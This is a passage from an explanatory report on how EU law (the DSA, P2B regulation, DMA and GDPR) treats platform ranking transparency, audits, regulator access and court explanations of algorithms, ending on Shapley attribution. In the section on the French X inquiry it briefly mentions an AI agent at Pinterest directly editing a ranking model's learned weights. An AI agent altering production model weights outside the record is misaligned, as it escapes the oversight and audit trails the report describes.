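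Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act forbids "gatekeepers", the very large companies that the Commission designates, from ranking their own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. It also requires them to apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking. Article 7 of the P2B regulation only requires a platform to describe any such favouritism. A model can favour the platform's own brand without receiving the brand as an input, so a learned feature that responds to that brand would be relevant evidence. An investigator would more likely start, though, by comparing the positions of similar products.

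### Enforcement

The European Union's regulation requires each member state to ensure "adequate and effective enforcement", but according to Recital 46, they need not impose fines or have authorities act on their own initiative. Trade associations and public bodies can ask a court to stop a breach. The regulation requires no annual audit and gives sellers no right to see the data behind a description. A seller who doubts the description has little evidence besides changes in their own ranking position.

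National authorities have taken some action, including an Italian order to the refurbished-goods marketplace Refurbed and French action on the travel platform Booking. These cases can clarify Article 5 only if an authority compares a company's description of its ranking with evidence of how the ranking works. An authority can check that the terms list parameters without making this comparison.

### The proposed repeal

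In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to repeal the P2B regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to member states, put the expected savings from the whole package at €5 billion in administrative costs for businesses by 2029. According to the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026), the Commission maintains that the proposal preserves existing standards of protection.

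According to the Council's June 2026 note, governments had substantially converged on the P2B part, but many delegations had repeatedly complained that the proposal lacked an impact assessment. EU leaders wanted an agreement by the end of the year. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026), but Parliament has been slower. Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation, reported in early December that talks there had paused because of a split in the largest political group, the EPP (*Digital Omnibus*). Article 5 remains in force for now.

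Repeal would also affect the Digital Markets Act, which borrows definitions from the P2B regulation, including its definition of a search engine. Göhsl argues in the online publication ProMarket that legislators would have to renegotiate the act before repealing the regulation.

On larger marketplaces, Article 27 of the DSA would still require platforms to disclose the main ranking parameters and the reasons for their relative importance, and sellers could read the information that consumer law provides for shoppers. These sellers would lose the right to an adequate understanding of how the ranking treats their goods, the specific requirement that platforms explain the effects of payment, and the guaranteed 15 days' notice. On marketplaces too small for Article 27, sellers would have to rely on the notices for shoppers, which need not give reasons.

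Website owners would lose more, because Article 27 does not seem to cover search engines and the consumer-law duty exempts them. Without Article 5(2), none of these laws would expressly require a search engine to publish its main parameters, although a search engine that is a gatekeeper would still have to apply transparent conditions to its ranking. The 2020 guidelines would also lose both the article they interpret and their legal basis. The DSA has no equivalent to the recital that calls for "actual data".

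## What can auditors and regulators demand to see?

Sellers who doubt a platform's description of its ranking have no right to see the data behind it. The DSA gives others that kind of access, but only to very large platforms and search engines. The table lists their powers roughly from shallowest to deepest, according to the Council of the EU's published text.

| Power | Who can use it | What the company must provide |
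|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit (Article 37) | An independent auditor, whom the company hires and pays | All relevant data, access to premises and answers to questions |
| Explanation on request (Article 40(3)) | The European Commission or the national regulator | An account of the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms |
| Research access (Article 40(4)) | Vetted researchers, through the national regulator | Data needed to study systemic risks |
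| Inspection (Article 69) | The European Commission | Entry to premises, copies of records, and access to and explanations of its algorithms |
| Monitoring order (Article 72) | The European Commission | Access to its databases and algorithms, with explanations |

The national regulator is the authority of the country where the company has its EU base.

Much of this access is for checking how companies handle "systemic risks". Under Article 34, they must assess at least once a year whether their service spreads illegal content or harms fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors or people's well-being. They must also consider "whether and how" the design of their recommender systems influences these risks, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures in response. The word "how" comes closer to requiring a causal explanation than anything in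 Article 27. But a causal account of harm has to cover what people watch and how it affects them, and most of that happens outside the model.

### The yearly audit

An auditor must check every duty in the DSA's due diligence chapter, including the notice on main parameters and the risk assessment. The auditor's conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A company that receives recommendations has one month to explain how it will carry them out or why it will not. It must then publish the reports, but can remove confidential information from the public versions.

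*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) sets detailed rules for these audits. Auditors must reach their conclusions with a "reasonable level of assurance", defined as high but not absolute. Their evidence must be relevant and sufficient to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion, and reliable in their own professional judgment. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for any of these standards.

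Before an audit starts, the company must give the auditor a description of its internal controls and an explanation of the relevant algorithmic systems and how they interact. The auditor can also demand any data necessary for the audit, including personal data, and access to IT systems, test environments and staff. An error in a test environment counts as a misstatement by the company, just like an error in a document. This matters for any analysis of a model, because even a perfect explanation of a test copy is no use if users get a different version.

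### Whose standard does the auditor apply?

Article 10 of the audit regulation requires auditors to base their criteria on information from the company, including the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. A company using the toy ranker could count a signal as "most significant" if removing it lowers the average score across all viewers by at least 0.03. Following the author meets this threshold, at 0.042, but an earlier reply does not, at 0.021. The company mentions only following in its notice, and the auditor repeats the measurement and approves the notice. Another company with the same ranker could measure each signal only among the viewers who have it, which would put the reply first, and its auditor could approve that notice too.

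An auditor who thinks a company's benchmark is poor can say so, but according to Recital 16 should still conclude "positive with comments" if the company meets it. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, rejects letting companies set the standard this way. He argues that a company's benchmarks can supply metrics, but the auditor has to interpret the DSA independently, because Article 37 requires an assessment of compliance with the law and not with the company's view of it. That argument is persuasive, since a delegated regulation cannot override the act it supplements. Still, auditors who prefer to defer to their clients can cite Recital 16.

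A common standard would reduce the problem. Article 44 of the DSA directs the Commission to promote voluntary standards for audits and for presenting information on the main parameters. Such a standard could specify how to measure significance and for which group of viewers.

### When must an auditor test the algorithm?

Auditors must always test the company's internal controls and analyse the available information about its algorithms. They must test the algorithms only if they have "reasonable doubts" or consider a test necessary. Doubts can come from their own professional scepticism or from outside sources, such as Commission guidance.

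In the recitals, the European Commission gives the disclosure duties of Article 27 as an example of where auditors should be able to design tests, because the recommender system is personalised and the company keeps updating it. Auditors can run tests in a simulated environment or on the live service, and these can include scraping data and deliberately trying to make the system fail. Holznagel argues that research, journalism and whistleblowers have given auditors ample reason to doubt how companies assess the risks of recommender systems.

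Auditors who test a sample must make it representative, and the regulation specifically mentions personalisation. The toy ranker shows why personalisation matters when sampling. A past reply affects a viewer's score only if the viewer also follows the author, and only 70 of the 1,000 viewers meet both conditions. An auditor who looked up the scores of 20 random viewers would have a 23% chance of including none of the 70, and would then find no sign that replies affect scores.

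### Room for evidence from inside a model

The audit regulation defines a test as "measurements, experiments or other checks, including checks of algorithmic systems". An attribution score is a measurement, and switching off part of a network to see what changes is an experiment. Audit evidence can be any information that supports the auditor's findings. Auditors can therefore use both attribution and mechanistic explanations, but the regulation doesn't mention either by name and no provision requires them.

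Two provisions give auditors a good reason to consider such evidence. Where the DSA requires a company to publish information, Article 10(6) requires the auditor to assess whether it is free from material errors or omissions that could make it misleading. This presumably applies to an Article 27 notice, which could well be misleading by omission if it described a learned response to tired viewers only with a broad label. Under Recital 30, tests can gather information the company has not documented, and a mechanistic analysis could find an undocumented criterion.

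Such evidence would still have to meet the general requirements. A finding about the main ranking model is relevant to the notice but may not be sufficient, since Recital 25 suggests analysing the interactions between all the algorithmic systems involved. The finding would also have to hold for the whole audit period, during which the company may retrain the model many times. An accounting firm may be unable to judge whether the analysis is reliable, but the regulation lets auditors subcontract technical work to specialists.

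### Explanations on request

Under Article 40(3), the Commission or the national regulator can require a company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithmic systems without waiting for an audit. This duty also covers search engines, according to the wording reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The Commission could therefore ask Google how it ranks web pages, even though Article 27 does not seem to oblige Google to tell users.

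Design documents would cover most of the request if the system were a handwritten formula. With a transformer, engineers could describe the input signals, the predictions it learned to make and the scoring weights that combine them, but it is unclear whether "functioning" also covers what the trained model does with its inputs. The article requires the company to explain, but does not expressly require it to do new research first.

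If the company has already studied its model, the results probably fall under "testing". Google's engineers, for example, broke the output of the DeepRank model into components that resembled older, readable signals. A European regulator could ask for that kind of analysis without having to show that the law required Google to produce it.

Trade secrets give a company less protection from regulators than from the public. Regulators must take due account of trade secrets when they handle data, but Article 40 does not list them as a ground for refusing a regulator's request.

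### Access for researchers

*The legal significance of independent research based on Article 40 DSA* explains that companies could once withhold any data from researchers because no law obliged them to share it. Article 40(4) of the DSA now lets the national regulator order a company to give data to "vetted" researchers. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. The delegated act on the procedure came into force on 29 October 2025, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Digital Services Act*.

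Researchers may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU and the measures against them. If they want to check whether an Article 27 notice is true, they must connect that question to such a risk. This is often possible, for instance when a notice omits a criterion that pushes harmful videos to teenagers.

A company has 15 days to ask for changes to a request, either because it does not have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides within another 15 days. Learned weights are data in the ordinary sense, but a company would almost certainly object to handing them over. A plausible compromise is for the company to run the researchers' analysis on its own machines and return the results. The researchers could then obtain attribution scores without holding the model, though they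 would have to trust the company to run the right version.

Researchers have a separate right under Article 40(12) to data that anyone can see on the platform, whether or not they belong to a university or similar body. Companies should supply this data in real time when possible, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that some platforms alluded to possible legal action against researchers and campaign groups, and that platforms have been restricting access to stop AI competitors from training on their data.

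### Inspections and orders

The Commission's strongest powers are in Articles 69 and 72. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and require access to algorithms, and they can bring outside experts. If the company resists, national authorities must help, by force if necessary. A national judge can check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive but cannot question whether the inspection is needed.

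Article 72 lets the Commission order a company to give access to its databases and algorithms without an inspection. The Commission can also appoint experts to assist it, and it can order the company to keep documents. A company that refuses an inspection or disobeys an order risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover.

These powers best suit a mechanistic analysis, which requires reading a model's internal state while it runs, changing parts of it and recording what happens. The DSA does not define "access" to an algorithm. Access should logically include the learned weights, because without them a neural network's code reveals almost nothing about how it ranks. But a company could argue that it had complied by letting officials read the code on a screen. It is also unclear whether a saved copy of a model counts as a document that the company must keep. If it does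 not, the version that ranked the posts under investigation may no longer exist when the experts arrive.

### What auditors did in the first round

Companies published the first 19 audit reports at the end of 2024. Three large firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, wrote 17 of them (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). Solarova and colleagues compared four reports in detail. The auditors had followed ISAE 3000, an international standard that uses techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting records, interviewing managers and repeating a procedure to see whether it works.

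Their checks of the feed controls required by Article 27(3) differed widely:

| Service | Auditor | Reported check |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Compared the system's outputs before and after changing the options, and found that the choices influenced the main parameters |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | Confirmed that users could find the control and change their choice at any time |
| TikTok | KPMG | Could not obtain enough evidence to tell whether the options worked throughout the period |

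EY ran a simple behavioural test on YouTube, but for Meta's services it reported only that the control existed. The YouTube report gives no figure for how much the options changed. The Facebook and Instagram reports are nearly identical, although the two services have different users and patterns of use. Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions, so the confidential annexes may contain more.

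KPMG's statement is the most informative of the three. TikTok had changed its recommender systems during the year, and KPMG lacked evidence about all the changes. An auditor who had fully explained the model as it was in one month would still have lacked that evidence for the other months.

According to Solarova and colleagues, TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other companies received positive ones despite comparable problems. This is hard to reconcile with the audit regulation, under which a negative conclusion requires reasonable assurance that the company broke the rule. An auditor who lacks evidence should instead explain why no conclusion was possible. Companies may therefore get better results from auditors who examine them less closely.

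EY made one check that bears directly on the content of an Article 27 notice. According to its report on YouTube, quoted by Holznagel, EY inspected the recommender model's documentation and code and found that the main parameters matched those in the company's Transparency Center. This check can reasonably detect a notice that names signals the system never receives. But code shows which signals enter a trained model, not how much the model relies on them. If the toy ranker were a neural network, its code would show that both signals go in, but not that an earlier reply counts only for viewers who follow the author.

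In the same report, EY declines to give "any form of assurance" about how YouTube's algorithms work or how the company designs and monitors them. KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording elsewhere. Holznagel takes this to mean that the firms have given up on substantive auditing of algorithms. The firms may only be limiting their liability, but even then, readers cannot treat a positive conclusion as confirmation that someone checked how the model works.

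The firms were just as reluctant to interpret the law. EY and Meta agreed in their contract that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and EY mostly copied the text of each article as its audit criterion. FTI Consulting, which audited X, was less reluctant. It used readability tests to judge whether X's terms were in clear language, and it disclosed the benchmark. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found the auditors' terms and expectations so inconsistent that their results on recommender systems are very difficult to compare.

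### The second round

Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports by late November 2025, only AliExpress and X had changed auditors, according to Albert. X's previous auditor, FTI, had been the only firm to issue negative conclusions on risk management, partly because of basic gaps in how X assessed the influence of its recommender systems. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations and then hired BDO, which reached no conclusion on any duty that the Commission was investigating.

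EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong to an industry group that advises auditors in many cases to withhold a conclusion during an investigation, because the Commission may have evidence that the auditor has not seen. As a result, the audits reveal least about the recommender systems that worry regulators most. Holznagel finds no support for this advice in Article 37, and points out that the auditors did not accuse the companies of withholding anything.

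The scope of the audits expanded. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, published by Compact, reports that five of the seven platforms that had signed a code of conduct on hate speech included it in their 2025 audits. But most of the problems auditors found concerned administrative duties. KPMG's review of the 2024/2025 reports found the most negative opinions on Article 16(5), which requires platforms to tell people promptly what they decided about reported content and how to challenge it. On this point, 43% of the reports were negative. Auditors can check compliance with Article 16(5) using records and timestamps, but there is no agreed way to check whether a criterion is "most significant".

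The reports also come late for systems that change quickly. Google's second audit covered the year to 31 May 2025, and EY completed it that August. When the second-round reports appeared in late November, the oldest behaviour they covered was almost 18 months old. None of these accounts of the second round describes an auditor examining a trained model's internals.

### What evidence did the Commission use against TikTok?

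The European Commission has issued two sets of preliminary findings about the risks of TikTok's feed. In the February 2026 set, it found that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm from addictive features, including infinite scroll, autoplay and a highly personalised recommender system. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists the evidence: TikTok's risk assessments, its internal data and documents, its answers to requests for information, published research and interviews with experts. The Commission found, for instance, that TikTok had disregarded how much time minors spent on the app at night and how often users opened it, both of which can be calculated from usage logs.

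The November findings concern the recommender system more directly, because the Commission objects to how the feed repeats videos on harmful themes. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. They found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

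TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", a set of models meant to avoid showing a series of similar videos on themes that could become harmful through repetition. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the evidence for this safeguard in the company's 2025 risk assessment. TikTok rated a whole category of engagement risks together, at "Medium-High" before safeguards and "Medium" after, and did not disclose how much repetition it tolerates. Part of its evidence for the lower rating was the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules. But dispersion deals with videos that do not break the rules, so removals cannot show whether it works.

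A better test is to count how often people see several videos in a row on the same theme, with and without dispersion. According to an internal review that Bloomberg reported, TikTok kept a control group of about 10% of its users who did not get design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. Comparing that group with other users would measure the effect of the changes on real people. The Commission can demand such data, and the audit regulation requires auditors to compare how a company dealt with risks before and after it introduced a measure.

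A mechanistic explanation could show something different, for example that the model represents sadness as a theme and ranks sad videos higher for anyone who lingers on one. That might help engineers fix the problem, or help the Commission rebut a claim that the pattern was accidental. But the findings depend on how long the runs of similar videos are and whether they harm anyone, which the explanation would not reveal. The same is probably true of the July 2026 case against Instagram and Facebook, which also concerns addictive design.

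Outsiders cannot fully evaluate the Commission's methods because officials keep the specific tests secret so that platforms cannot game them. The Commission created the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency to help enforce the DSA, and officials said they had spent two and a half years building their investigative tools. TikTok has the right to examine and challenge the evidence, but independent researchers cannot repeat the tests.

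### Checking a remedy

Checking whether a company has fixed its recommender system may be harder than showing that the system causes harm. Martin reports that the Commission wants TikTok to recommend videos based on what users say they want, rather than on implicit signals such as how long they watch. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

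If TikTok stopped feeding viewing time to its models, engineers could show this from the data pipeline. If it kept the signal but promised to give it a smaller role, someone would have to measure how much the models still relied on it, which attribution is designed to do. A model might also reconstruct viewing time from other inputs, such as how many videos a person gets through in an hour. An analyst could check for this by switching off any learned feature that tracks viewing time.

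Such tests could be carried out under Article 75 of the DSA. A company that the Commission finds in breach of its risk duties must submit an action plan that includes an independent audit of the remedies and specifies the auditors and their methods. The Commission then decides whether the plan is sufficient, and could reject one in which the auditors would only inspect documents. Article 75 does not apply to breaches of Article 27, so a company with a misleading notice would not have to submit such a plan.

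## What do courts accept as an explanation of an algorithm?

Users can sue a company, although they cannot order an audit or inspect its servers. The leading EU judgment on what the company must then explain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerns a credit score rather than a feed. It interprets Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. This article entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

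### A ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the judgment as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that a trade secret excused it from disclosing more. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that she was entitled to a better explanation. The city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling declined to enforce it because it found that the agency had already told her enough.

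CK took the matter to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to provide. The expert concluded that it had to provide at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. So that she could check this information, the agency would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information the agency had given CK showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment that lost her the contract.

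### Explaining what the company actually did

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and a company must give one even if its system is complex. The explanation's main purpose is to let people use their rights under Article 22 GDPR to give their view of an automated decision and contest it.

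According to the judgment, a company does not meet this standard by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the process. A full circuit diagram of a ranking model would fail for the same reason. A simple but untrue account would also fail, because the company must explain what it "actually applied". If the agency's real assessment of CK differed from the one it described to her, it has to explain how it reached the real one.

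The Court also suggested that a national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. Engineers can find this out with a behavioural test, so if the national court accepted this simpler explanation, the company could meet this part of the GDPR without a mechanistic one.

### Trade secrets

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

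A mechanistic explanation could therefore serve both CK, who needs a few plain sentences, and a judge or court-appointed expert, who could examine the formula or, for a feed, the ranking model. The Court did not say how the judge should check that the plain sentences match the model. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to verify it herself. The Court gave no direct answer about the logic and pointed out only that she has a separate right to check the accuracy of her personal data.

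### When is a recommendation a "decision"?

The right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) depends on Article 22, which covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way. Feeds easily meet the first condition, because no employee reviews the order of posts before a user sees it. It is less clear whether showing someone a post affects them enough to meet the second.

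In September 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, wrote in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* that "it cannot be excluded" that presenting specific content through a recommender system is a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, notably when it can have serious consequences for individuals. That wording leaves most ordinary recommendations outside Article 22 but doesn't create a general exemption.

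The EDPB's consultation draft (2025) gave housing and job offers as examples. Someone who never sees a suitable flat or vacancy may lose a home or an income. The draft drew on older guidance, under which an effect is significant if it could substantially change a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact or, at the extreme, exclude or discriminate against people. It also repeated the advice that companies explain the logic of their profiling even where Article 22 does not apply.

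Industry objected to the draft. Meta argued that it misinterpreted the GDPR and extended data protection concepts into content regulation, which Meta considered outside the board's remit. The EDPB (2026) counted 33 consultation responses, 18 of them from companies and business associations. Several respondents criticised the application of Article 22 to recommender systems. The board clarified that not all recommender systems pose risks, but it kept the possibility that some recommendations are decisions.

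A harmful series of videos is a difficult case because no single video about weight loss is likely to have a significant effect on a viewer, but several hundred might. A claimant could argue that the system's repeated choices amount to one decision, since the draft treats "decision" broadly enough to include many kinds of acts. The claimant would then ask the company to explain a pattern over months, which is a different task from explaining one score.

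### Why credit scores are an imperfect model for feeds

CK received one score, and she could ask what would have raised it enough to get her the contract. But a post competes with other posts, so the effect of changing a viewer's data also depends on how the rival posts score. Suppose the toy ranker fills a screen with three posts and scores our post at 0.50, because the viewer follows the author and has replied before. On a quiet evening the three rival posts score 0.60, 0.35 and 0.18. On a busy evening they score 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30.

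| Viewer's data | Score of our post | Place on the quiet evening | Place on the busy evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows and has replied | 0.50 | 2nd | 2nd |
| Follows only | 0.20 | 3rd | 4th (not shown) |
| Has replied only | 0.10 | 4th (not shown) | 4th (not shown) |

The statement "You would not have seen this post if you had never replied to its author" is true on the busy evening and false on the quiet one, even though the ranker is the same. An explanation of the model's score alone would leave out this difference.

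A credit scoring system judges a person using that person's own data, whereas a feed uses data about viewers to decide who sees an author's posts. A musician whose posts stop reaching people may have suffered a real loss, but much of the explanation would involve predictions about thousands of other users, whose privacy the law also protects. If the musician sold through a company, the company itself could not use the GDPR, which protects only natural persons.

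The remedies also suit credit scoring better than ranking. CK could correct her data or ask a human to reconsider, and a new decision might get her the phone contract. Few people would benefit from having an employee reconsider the position of a post they have already seen. The Vienna expert's check is also harder to apply to ranking, because it needs a year of scores calculated by one rule, and a platform may retrain its ranking model many times a year.

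### Uber and Ola

Ride-hailing is closer to ranking, because a platform that assigns a trip chooses one driver over others. Drivers for Uber and Ola went to Dutch courts to obtain their data and the logic of the systems that managed their work. In the first rulings, their right to the logic depended on whether Article 22 applied (EU Law Analysis, 2021). In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely granted the drivers' requests in three cases. It treated ride assignment, pricing, driver ratings, fraud scores and account deactivation as automated decisions, according to *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (Lomas, 2023).

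The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human reviews of Uber's decisions were only symbolic, rejecting Uber's argument that people took part in them, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The court also held that trade secrets could not justify withholding information relevant to explaining the decisions. The Court of Justice took a less strict approach two years later, so a Dutch court would now have to weigh the trade secret against the driver's interest in each case.

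One of the rulings dealt with "batched matching", Uber's system for pairing drivers with passengers, and with how Uber calculated prices in advance. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court required information complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. Uber had sent only a PDF with a general description of the data. A standard main-parameters notice under Article 27 of the DSA would probably fail this test too, because it gives all users the same explanation.

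These rulings suggest that a ranking can come under Article 22 when someone's income depends on it. A self-employed seller or host could argue that losing a place in search results is much like losing trips. The argument is plausible, but a marketplace can reply that it ranks offers and that any effect on the seller comes from shoppers' choices.

The drivers won their case but did not immediately get an explanation. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not given two drivers, from the UK and Portugal, the required transparency about their automated dismissals. Uber had to pay €584,000, according to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* (2023). That amount equals 146 days of non-compliance at €4,000 a day.

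### Bits of Freedom v Meta

The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta under the DSA. In its summons, the group described the workings of Meta's profiled feeds as largely secret and incomprehensible to users, but the orders it won concern the choice of feed. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court found that Facebook and Instagram breached Article 27(3), on feed controls, and Article 38, on the option of a feed without profiling.

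Both services switched people back to a profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved to another section. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, quotes the court's reasoning that having to choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy. The court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice until the user changes it, and to make the non-profiled feed easier to reach. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the orders apply only to users in the Netherlands.

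Meta appealed, then withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law, though it intends to contest that finding in full proceedings. On 10 March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*). Meta had changed its interface for most Dutch users by then. It has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which can review how the lower courts applied the law but cannot reassess the facts.

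Meta also argued that such matters belong to the European Commission and other regulators rather than national courts. Fabbri rejects this as legally unsound, and the rulings show that Dutch judges will apply Article 27 at a private organisation's request. A similar claim could in principle target a misleading list of main parameters under Article 27(1) and (2). But it would be much harder to prove that the list is misleading than that an app failed to keep a user's setting, which anyone could see on a phone.

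The appeal judgment also suggests how judges handle technical claims in urgent proceedings. Bits of Freedom argued that a small "v" next to the "For You" label did not make it clear enough that users could switch feeds. Meta explained that the symbol was a downward arrow that opens a menu, which Bits of Freedom did not contradict. The court found it "sufficiently plausible" that users would understand. A judge in such fast proceedings could similarly accept a company's account of its ranking model if the other side had no means of disputing it.

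### The French inquiry into X

In July 2025 the Paris prosecutor's office ordered the gendarmerie to conduct a criminal investigation of X on suspicion of tampering with the operation of an automated data processing system and fraudulently extracting data, both as part of an organised gang. Heise online's *Manipulation* reports that the investigation focused on how X's algorithm selects posts. The Associated Press' *Elon Musk's X platform investigated in France for alleged data tampering* reports that the prosecutors acted after making their own checks and receiving information from French researchers and public institutions. X denied the allegations and called the investigation politically motivated.

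The inquiry later expanded to cover Grok, X's AI system. In February 2026 the authorities searched X's Paris offices and summoned its owner, Elon Musk, and its former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to hearings in April. According to JURIST's *France prosecutors search platform X offices for alleged cybercrimes* (2026), the prosecutor's office said biased algorithms may have distorted data processing and influenced what users saw. In May, Davies's *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France* (2026) reported that prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation into Musk and the company.

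An allegation of tampering raises the questions of what changed in the system, when, and who changed it. Investigators would look first at code records, scoring weights and staff messages. Those records may not be enough if someone edited the learned weights directly, as an AI agent did at Pinterest. Experts could then compare saved versions of the model and test whether the later one contains a part that promotes certain posts. Finding such a part would be strong evidence of what changed but weak evidence of intent, because ordinary training can produce the same part without anyone planning it.

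### How a mechanistic explanation would fare in court

None of the judgments above concerned a mechanistic explanation, but they suggest a judge would ask whether such an explanation is relevant to the decision in dispute, understandable to people, reliable, and open to challenge by the other side. These four tests are an inference from the cases, not an established legal standard.

Requiring explanations to be relevant would exclude many otherwise sound findings. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the assessment that led to CK being refused a contract, so a platform should have to explain the model version that ranked the disputed item for the person suing. An average across users or an analysis of a newer model would not be enough. An account of the main model would also be irrelevant if a filter had removed a seller's offer before the model could rank it. The platform would need to have kept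 the old version and its inputs.

How simple an explanation must be depends on who receives it. The person affected must get a short, plain one, and the Court of Justice has ruled out a step-by-step technical account for this purpose. A judge can hear a fuller explanation from an expert. In both cases someone must put a learned feature into words, and the choice of words can affect the case. An analyst might call the same feature "interest in fitness" or "anxiety about weight", so the expert should show the judge examples of what activates it.

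To establish that an explanation is reliable, an expert would first have to show that the company had handed over the model it actually used. With the toy ranker, anyone who has the formula and the viewer's data can recalculate the score of 0.50 by hand, which is roughly what the Vienna expert's list would have allowed CK to do. For a transformer, the expert would run the saved version and check that it gives the recorded score. This confirms which model the platform used but not why it gave that score. The expert would have to prove the mechanistic account separately, with tests that intervene on the model's parts. A court should be especially careful with an explanation that a company prepared for its own defence, since the company may be able to manipulate attribution scores and can choose which findings to present.

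The right to contest an explanation is the hardest to secure. An opposing expert would need to run other tests on the model, not just read the company's report. The EU's trade secrets directive shows how a court can allow this without making the model public. In lawsuits over the misuse of trade secrets, a judge can limit access to documents and hearings to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. The directive does not expressly extend these rules to GDPR claims for an explanation, but a court could adopt similar ones where national procedure allows.

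Cost may be a greater obstacle than secrecy. CK's dispute was over €10 a month, and more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the Court of Justice's judgment. Few people in her position could pay a specialist to examine a ranking model with billions of weights. An organisation such as Bits of Freedom might be able to. Alternatively, the court could appoint a single expert with access to the company's systems, as long as both sides could propose tests and question the results.

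## Can attribution scores identify the main parameters?

An auditor or court expert with access to a ranking model can use an attribution method to give each input signal a number for how much it contributed to a score. A platform could sort the signals by these numbers and call the top ones its main parameters. But an analyst has to make several technical choices to produce the numbers, and some of those choices can change the order.

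### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earn together. Here the input signals are the players and the model's output is what they earn. The analyst starts with no signals, adds them one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. A signal's contribution can depend on which others are already there, so the analyst goes through every possible order and takes the average. Standke, Gatterbauer and Kimelfeld (2026), in *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions*, give the usual formula, which for signal i is:

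φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

There are n signals, S is any set of signals that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of signals in S. The sum runs over all such sets. v(S) is the model's output when only the signals in S are known. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the signals in which exactly those in S come before i, and the second is the change in the model's output when i is added to S.

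According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the Shapley value is the only method that meets four conditions. The signals' shares add up to the total, interchangeable signals get equal shares, a signal that never changes anything gets zero, and when two models are added together, each signal's share is the sum of its shares in the separate models. Exact calculation covers every possible set of signals, which is impractical for even 40 signals because they form more than a trillion sets. SHAP, a popular software tool, therefore estimates the values from a sample of the sets.

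### Two orders of importance for one viewer

The formula does not specify how to calculate v(S). Most trained models cannot run with a signal missing, so the analyst has to put something in its place.

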